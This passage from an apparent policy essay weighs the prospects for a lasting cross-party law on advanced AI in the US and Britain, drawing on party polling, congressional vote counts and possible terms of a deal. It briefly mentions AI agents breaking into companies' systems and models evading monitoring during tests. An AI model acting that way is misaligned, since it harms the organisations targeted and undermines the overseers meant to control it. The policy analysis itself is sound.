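In Quinnipiac's poll, 91 per cent of Americans said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Totals this high leave little room for disagreement between the parties. If a party's supporters make up a third of adults, at least about 73 per cent of them must favour guardrails and 58 per cent must favour the safety standards to produce these totals, even if everyone else favours both.

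In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans chose "regulatory guardrails" over no regulation (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The guardrails would require companies to prevent their most advanced models from evading human control or being used to make bioweapons.

The institute has a stake in the results. It says it exists to educate people about the "urgent need for public oversight" of AI, and it has a sister group that lobbies for AI policy, according to its *New Polling* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigned against blocking state AI laws, polled voters on the issue three times in 2025 and reported overwhelming opposition to blocking them in both parties (Institute for Family Studies, 2026). Sponsors like these can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to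 ask and which answers to put in the headline.

Pollsters without such a stake have found similar general support for rules. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March 2026 that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In May a POLITICO poll found Trump voters more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris's voters, but sceptical of letting the industry develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, said Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome" (*Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*, 2026).

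The "guardrails" option also came with no stated drawback, and few people will choose "no regulation" when the alternative prevents bioweapons and has no apparent downside. One possible downside is falling behind China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters that asked about this in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Losing the lead is still rather abstract, and a harder test would set AI testing against a rise in the respondent's own taxes, as POLITICO did with party endorsements in 2025.

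### How wording changes the consensus

The AI Policy Institute put several versions of the choice to the same people, so its poll shows how much the wording matters.

| Policy, and the alternative if there was one | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 73% | 56% |
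| The same ban, rather than guardrails | 26% | 18% |
| Safety review before release, compared to the review of new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 56% | 65% |

When the only alternative offered was no regulation, 63 per cent of voters, including majorities in both parties, chose to ban AI systems more powerful than today's. Only 21 per cent chose an almost identical ban when the alternative was guardrails. Many people who chose the ban in the first question evidently wanted some kind of rule and took the only one on offer. Campaigners for and against a ban could therefore each cite an accurate figure. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a third version of the question, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

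The gap between the parties also depends on the wording. It is five points on guardrails and 17 when the choice is between a ban and no regulation. Republicans are more supportive than Democrats of national security testing, perhaps because the question mentions weapons and the federal government, which Trump runs. In its report, the AI Policy Institute calls party differences "negligible" and says the widest is 11 points, on export controls, but its full results contain wider ones. However, the sample included only about 340 Republicans, so a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

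More than four-fifths of voters in each party agreed with the institute's statement about losing control of AI, but the statement combines the claim that the risk is serious with the claim that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. A respondent who doubted the first claim but accepted the second had no way to say so.

Two pollsters found different amounts of consensus on international AI agreements. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety", 49 per cent of Republicans were in favour and 33 per cent were against. A month earlier, Fox News had asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans chose acting independently (Fox News,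 2026). A Republican leader who read only the first poll might underestimate how many of the party's voters would resist a treaty.

### Agreement that decides few votes

The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Many of those who expect extinction evidently vote on other issues, so a leader who ignores their fear may lose little support.

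Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In April, 51 per cent of voters said Democrats would handle it better and 46 per cent said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026). In the NBC poll, a third of respondents said neither party was handling it well, according to The Washington Times (2026). This could make agreement easier, because neither party has a lead to protect, but it also gives neither a strong reason to act first.

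A disaster could quickly change how voters think about AI. Writers at The Argument compare AI with abortion. Polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections.

### Britain and other countries

We know of no British poll that tracks views of extreme AI risk by party over several years. The closest evidence is *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,029 in Britain. Participants chose between pairs of invented regulatory plans. Across the seven countries, they were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States.

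People's choices depended significantly on how risky they thought AI was, but not on whether they were on the left or right. This suggests that Labour and Conservative voters may not be far apart, but ideology is not the same as party, and the result combines seven countries. The plans covered AI at work, in policing and in war, but not human extinction or permanent loss of control.

### Did voters or leaders move first?

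The two parties' voters swapped positions on trust soon after the presidency changed parties, so they were probably responding to who was in charge. The change in general concern is harder to explain, because Biden's executive order, the 2024 Republican platform and Trump's return to office all came between Pew's 2023 and 2025 surveys. Any of them could have made Republicans less worried.

Democrats were already more worried than Republicans about AI threatening humanity in 2025, before Trump called the danger a "hoax" and Hakeem Jeffries called for slower development in September 2026. Those statements came too late to have created the gap, though they may have widened it. Democratic voters seem to have become more worried with little guidance from their party, whose 2024 platform barely mentioned the danger. They may have been reacting against Trump's enthusiasm for AI, as experiments on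 party cues would predict, or against AI companies and the threat to jobs.

Conservatives' fear of extinction was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, but Trump's administration may still have affected it. News of AI agents breaking into companies' systems may have made conservatives more afraid while their leaders' optimism reassured them, and the two effects may have offset each other.

Polls that sample different people each time can't separate these forces. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel could, because it interviewed the same 1,241 Americans in early 2026 and again in June or July. Asking them about AI once more would show which of them changed their minds after Trump and Jeffries spoke, much as Gabriel Lenz's panels did for earlier elections.

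## What a lasting cross-party agreement would require

Voters in both American parties would accept rules for advanced AI, so the main obstacles to a lasting agreement lie with party leaders and legislatures. Earlier agreements on other dangers suggest six conditions that help one to last:

1. The parties describe the danger in the same way.
2. Leaders of both parties acknowledge it at about the same time, so that neither party owns the issue.
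3. Both parties can accept at least one measure against it.
4. The measure has a legal form that a single successor cannot cancel.
5. A permanent body has a budget and a duty to report on the danger.
6. Some people would lose by repeal and are able to resist it.

A policy can last without meeting all six conditions. The Affordable Care Act survived without cross-party agreement because millions of patients and many hospitals would have been worse off if it were repealed. Congress passed the 1988 Medicare law with large majorities in both chambers, but repealed it within a year and a half because the pensioners who paid for it wanted it gone. Nunn–Lugar ran for two decades even though Congress had to approve its funding every year. Strength on one condition can apparently make up for weakness on another, but there are too few cases to show by how much.

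### How far the parties have got

American politicians come closest to agreeing on how to describe the risk when they talk about misuse. Donald Trump's officials and the Senate negotiators both accept that AI could help people build weapons. State laws cover more than misuse. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes as they stood in June 2026. Every American bill in the comparison covers weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. California's SB 53 added loss of control in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. But Democrats ran all three states, so the wording is weak evidence of what Republicans would accept. Describing the risk in terms of specific events might win wider agreement. Trump calls AI destroying humanity a hoax, but he signed an accord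 that asks companies to stop their models from hacking into systems unintentionally.

In September 2026, Hakeem Jeffries and John Thune acknowledged a danger from AI within about ten days of each other. No other pair of American party leaders has come so close to a joint acknowledgement, but Trump dismissed the danger that same month. The midterm elections have since made the timing worse for an agreement. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reports that they plan a flurry of investigations and that Jeffries has not ruled out impeaching Trump again. If an AI bill is part of that programme, many Republican voters will see it as a Democratic measure and may oppose it for that reason. Republican leaders could make that opposition less likely by sponsoring the bill from the start, as Richard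 Lugar did with Sam Nunn.

In Britain, Labour and the Conservatives have not made matching statements. Andy Burnham has spoken of risks to national security, while the Conservatives have mostly left the subject to junior spokesmen.

For the permanent body, *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) proposed an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, with only three votes against the final bill. Company fees fund it, so it doesn't need money from Congress each year. House Republicans tried to abolish it through the 2025 budget bill, but Senate rules kept the clause out. The statute and the fees protected the board's existence, but they didn't stop the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission,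 which appoints the board, from pushing out its chair weeks later.

The American testing centre, CAISI, has less protection. The House draft of June 2026 would write existing federal AI programmes into law, but CAISI's authority would end after three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

Auditors and safety staff would lose work if Congress repealed an AI law. AI companies might lose too if the law overrides state laws, because repeal would bring those laws back and companies would again face several sets of rules instead of one. Preemption, which many Democrats dislike, would therefore give the industry a reason to defend the law, but only if Congress couldn't end the companies' duties without also ending the block on state laws. Otherwise, companies would gain by lobbying to end only the duties.

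### Votes needed in Congress

Democrats won at least 259 House seats on 3 November and Republicans at least 173, with three still undecided in early December. A recount in Minnesota should settle one on 8 December, and two run-offs in Louisiana should settle the others on 12 December (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, including two held by senators outside the party who caucus with it (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

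The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes in favour.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 of 100 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 | 31 (28 if Democrats win all three open seats) |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

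The filibuster lets 41 senators block most bills by refusing to end debate. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, expects it to survive into the new Congress. Chuck Schumer, who kept his post as the Democrats' Senate leader on 1 December, has refused to say whether he would change the filibuster.

A bill's sponsors could realistically win four Republican votes. Thune, Ted Cruz, Josh Hawley and Jerry Moran have each negotiated or sponsored a measure on extreme risk, and none of them had to defend a seat in 2026. But they backed different measures, and the Democrats are divided too. If five Democratic senators rejected a bill because it overrode state laws, its sponsors would need nine Republican votes.

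To override a Trump veto, Congress would need a quarter of Republican senators and about one in six House Republicans to vote against him. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him only once, on the annual defence bill. With his signature, a bill's sponsors would need seven fewer Republican senators and about 30 fewer House Republicans. Trump says he accepts "guardrails" but opposes "robust regulation", so he would probably be more willing to sign a law built on companies' own controls than one that required licences.

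A later government would also need a House majority, 60 senators and a willing president to repeal the law. No party has held 60 Senate seats since early 2010. If Republicans won the presidency and the House in 2028 and held 53 Senate seats, for example, they would still need seven Democratic senators.

A government that opposes a law has easier ways to weaken it than repeal. Budget bills need only 51 votes in the Senate, so the government could use one to cut the testing body's money or reduce a penalty to zero, as Republicans did with the Affordable Care Act's penalty in 2017. It could also appoint officials who don't enforce the law. And 51 senators can change the filibuster rule.

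In Britain, a party with 326 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons can pass or repeal a law without votes from other parties. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but not stop them. A Conservative government could therefore repeal any binding rules that Burnham's Labour government imposed on AI companies. A statute would protect an agreement much less than in the United States. A British agreement would have to rely more on public commitments from the opposition leader, on companies that had adapted to the rules, and on an independent body, like the Climate Change Committee, whose reports ministers must answer.

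### Possible terms of a deal

CSIS found four measures in all nine of the texts it compared. Developers must:

- write a safety framework, a plan for managing severe risks
- publish it, often with sensitive parts removed
- assess what dangerous things a model could do
- take steps to reduce those dangers.

The table treats these four as one term, because laws usually require them together. The other terms have less support.

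| Term | Record so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Law in California, New York and Illinois; also in the House bill and company proposals | A developer can comply with a vague plan |
| Incident reporting | In most of the laws and bills | Reports come after something has gone wrong |
| Outside audits | Law in Illinois; in the House bill; dropped in California and New York | Developers choose and pay the auditors |
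| Power to halt a model | Discussed in the Senate talks; dropped from state bills | Officials could misuse it or wait too long |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bills in Congress and the Commons, but no law | Hard to define, and other countries might not follow |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The remaining disagreement over reporting is mostly about deadlines, which parties can settle more easily than the question of who may stop a company. The European code of practice allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. One exception is a Michigan bill that would let developers decide whether to report at all.

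Lawmakers have repeatedly added requirements for outside audits to bills and then removed them. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out before the final vote. New York's did much the same with the RAISE Act. The European code requires outside evaluators, but exempts a developer that can't find suitable experts or whose model resembles one already shown to be safe. Illinois kept its audit requirement, which suggests that these requirements can survive industry opposition.

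California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. It also notes that when Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, no authority could have forced it to. Yet in June the Commerce Department used export controls to force another Anthropic model off the market. Since the government has already halted one model without clear rules, a statute could limit that power as well as grant it. That might appeal to Republicans like Thune who worry about giving the executive branch too much control.

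A ban on superintelligence is the term least likely to win support from both parties' leaders soon. The bill in Congress to impose one has no known Republican sponsor, and the British government has rejected Alex Sobel's bill.

Some measures can attract people who worry about different things. Arnold and Toner argued that campaigners concerned with existential danger and those concerned with present harms, such as surveillance and poor working conditions, both had reasons to want incident tracking, independent audits and more technical experts in government. Their article is about campaigners, not parties, but Democrats in Congress divided along similar lines over SB 1047. The article also suggested that federal agencies could require independent certification for some of the AI systems they buy, which would avoid imposing a general duty on the industry.

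### Preemption, injunctions, disclosure and liability

Preemption of state AI laws has opponents in both parties. Many Republicans defend their states' right to legislate. The House draft would block state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for federal audits and reporting. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected within two days of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Senate negotiators discussed a narrower trade in September. Rozen reported that states would lose power only over certain risks, such as someone using AI to design a biological or nuclear weapon. This version has better prospects because it would preserve state laws on children and musicians, which helped to defeat the ban proposed in 2025.

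An injunction is an order to stop doing something, in this case releasing or running a model. Thune fears giving the Commerce Department too much power, and Anthropic reportedly objected to a continuing power of this kind. The negotiators' answer was to let companies challenge a decision in federal court, but it matters who has to go to court first. If the department can act alone, the model stays off the market while the company sues. Requiring officials to persuade a judge first would leave the model available until they succeed, which could be too late. A compromise might let the department block a model for a short time unless a judge extended the block. Federal judges already issue temporary orders of up to 14 days in urgent cases, before a fuller hearing.

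Anthropic, an influential supporter of disclosure, reportedly wanted the Senate bill to require companies to tell the public about their systems' risks. The usual objections are that full publication would reveal trade secrets and show attackers a model's weak points. State laws deal with this by letting developers remove sensitive passages. A federal law could do the same while giving officials the complete version, since senators have already discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company is taking reasonable steps.

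Views on liability for AI harms cross party lines. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Hawley had joined the Democrat Dick Durbin on a bill with a similar aim in 2025. That same year Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, proposed protecting developers that published details of their models from some lawsuits over how professionals such as doctors used them. Technology companies tend to resist wider liability, and many Republicans have long wanted fewer lawsuits against business.

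Liability is also of limited use against extreme risk, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Lawsuits over smaller accidents could still make developers more careful.

### Objections to seeking consensus

Rival parties may agree only on measures too weak to help. CSIS calls the four common measures the "minimum common denominator". It cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. In another rating, the best company scored 34 per cent for risk management. Both ratings come from groups that want stricter safety practices, and they may be too harsh. Even so, a law that only required companies to keep doing what they already do would be poor protection.

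A weak law may also hold back later ones. CSIS suspects that California's SB 53 had this effect, because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved closer to it after it passed. But Illinois went further than California, and Britain later tightened its climate target within the framework both parties had accepted. A modest first law is a better compromise if it gives someone the power to strengthen it.

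The rule that makes a law hard to repeal also makes its mistakes hard to correct. The main duties in California's law apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimates above that threshold for only three models, and Mythos was not among them. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so the list was probably incomplete. Better methods could also make a model below the threshold as dangerous as one above it. New York's legislators at first tried to cover small models trained to imitate larger ones, then dropped the idea. European law handles the problem better because officials can apply its rules to a model below the law's threshold. An American law could let an agency update such details, but Thune resists giving agencies that rulemaking authority, which Maria Cantwell wants.

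Critics such as Trump's allies in Silicon Valley suspect that safety rules will protect the largest companies from competition. The proposed duties make this less likely, since they fall mainly on those companies. The FRONTIER Act varies its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A more serious worry is that large companies will help write a weak federal law and then rely on it to escape stricter state ones. CSIS found that largely the same few companies advised lawmakers on all the texts it compared, and that duties tended to disappear when the industry opposed them. Limiting preemption of state laws to the risks the federal law covers would reduce what companies could gain this way.

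One party acting alone may be faster. It certainly would be in Britain, where Labour has had the votes since July 2024 to pass the binding rules it promised. In Congress, Democrats can't act alone before 2029. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, reports that the party is divided over changing the filibuster. Even if Democrats changed it, Trump could veto the bills they passed, as Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out. If Democrats win the presidency in 2028 and abolish the filibuster, they could pass an AI law with 51 senators, but the next Republican government could repeal it with the same number.

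Speed may still matter more than durability. If Lord Fairfax is right that there may be only five years left to act, a law passed in 2027 that lasts four years is worth more than one passed in 2033 that lasts forty. The trade-off is smaller in a federal country, because a party can legislate alone in the states it governs while its leaders negotiate in Washington. State laws can also be a model for federal law, as they were for the House bill.

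### Review dates and triggers

Lawmakers who fear making a permanent mistake often ask for an expiry date, but this helps a law's opponents. Repealing a permanent law takes 60 senators, while an expiring one ends if 41 senators block its renewal, the Speaker won't hold a vote, or the president vetoes it. The federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, lapsed this way in 2004, although George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension. The House draft's three-year limits carry the same risk.

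A review date is safer, because the law stays in force while Congress considers changes. Congress could also let the testing body propose new thresholds that take effect unless lawmakers vote to reject them. Congress used a similar method to close military bases after the Cold War, when members agreed that some bases had to close but each wanted to save their own. That would let the body update outdated thresholds without supporters having to find 60 Senate votes again, though senators who distrust the executive branch would want a say in who runs the body.

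A trigger imposes a stricter duty when a stated event occurs. For example, testing could remain voluntary until a government evaluation finds that a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and then become compulsory for every model in that class. Sceptics who think this will never happen give up little by agreeing, and people who expect it get a binding promise. Thune's side and Cantwell's could use such a trigger to settle their dispute over whether testing should be compulsory.

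A company might avoid the tests that could set off a trigger, so the law would have to require those tests from the start. An official has to declare that the triggering event has happened, and a president could pressure that official. The first unmistakable loss of control over an AI system might also be irreversible, so a trigger for that danger should respond to early warnings, such as a model that evades monitoring during a test, rather than to deaths or damage.

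### Signs that an agreement is holding or failing

The earliest evidence will be whether the Senate bill gets a committee vote after the election and before the new Congress meets in January. Cruz mentioned a post-election vote to Everett and Gold. The table lists later signs.

| Where to look | Holding | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| Bills in 2027 | Leaders of both parties sponsor the same one | Each party promotes its own |
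| Platforms and manifestos | Rival parties name the danger and the measure | One promises repeal, or both drop the subject |
| The testing body | It has a steady budget and publishes on time | Its posts stay empty, or ministers narrow its work |
| AI companies | They ask the next government to keep the rules | They seek exemptions, or change auditors after a bad report |
| The days after an incident | Party leaders call for the same inquiry | Each party blames the other's policy |

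A party's support for a policy may weaken before its leaders say so, as it did before Kemi Badenoch pledged to repeal the Climate Change Act. A new leader's first budget, appointments and whipped votes on AI would therefore be better evidence of commitment than a speech repeating that the danger is serious.
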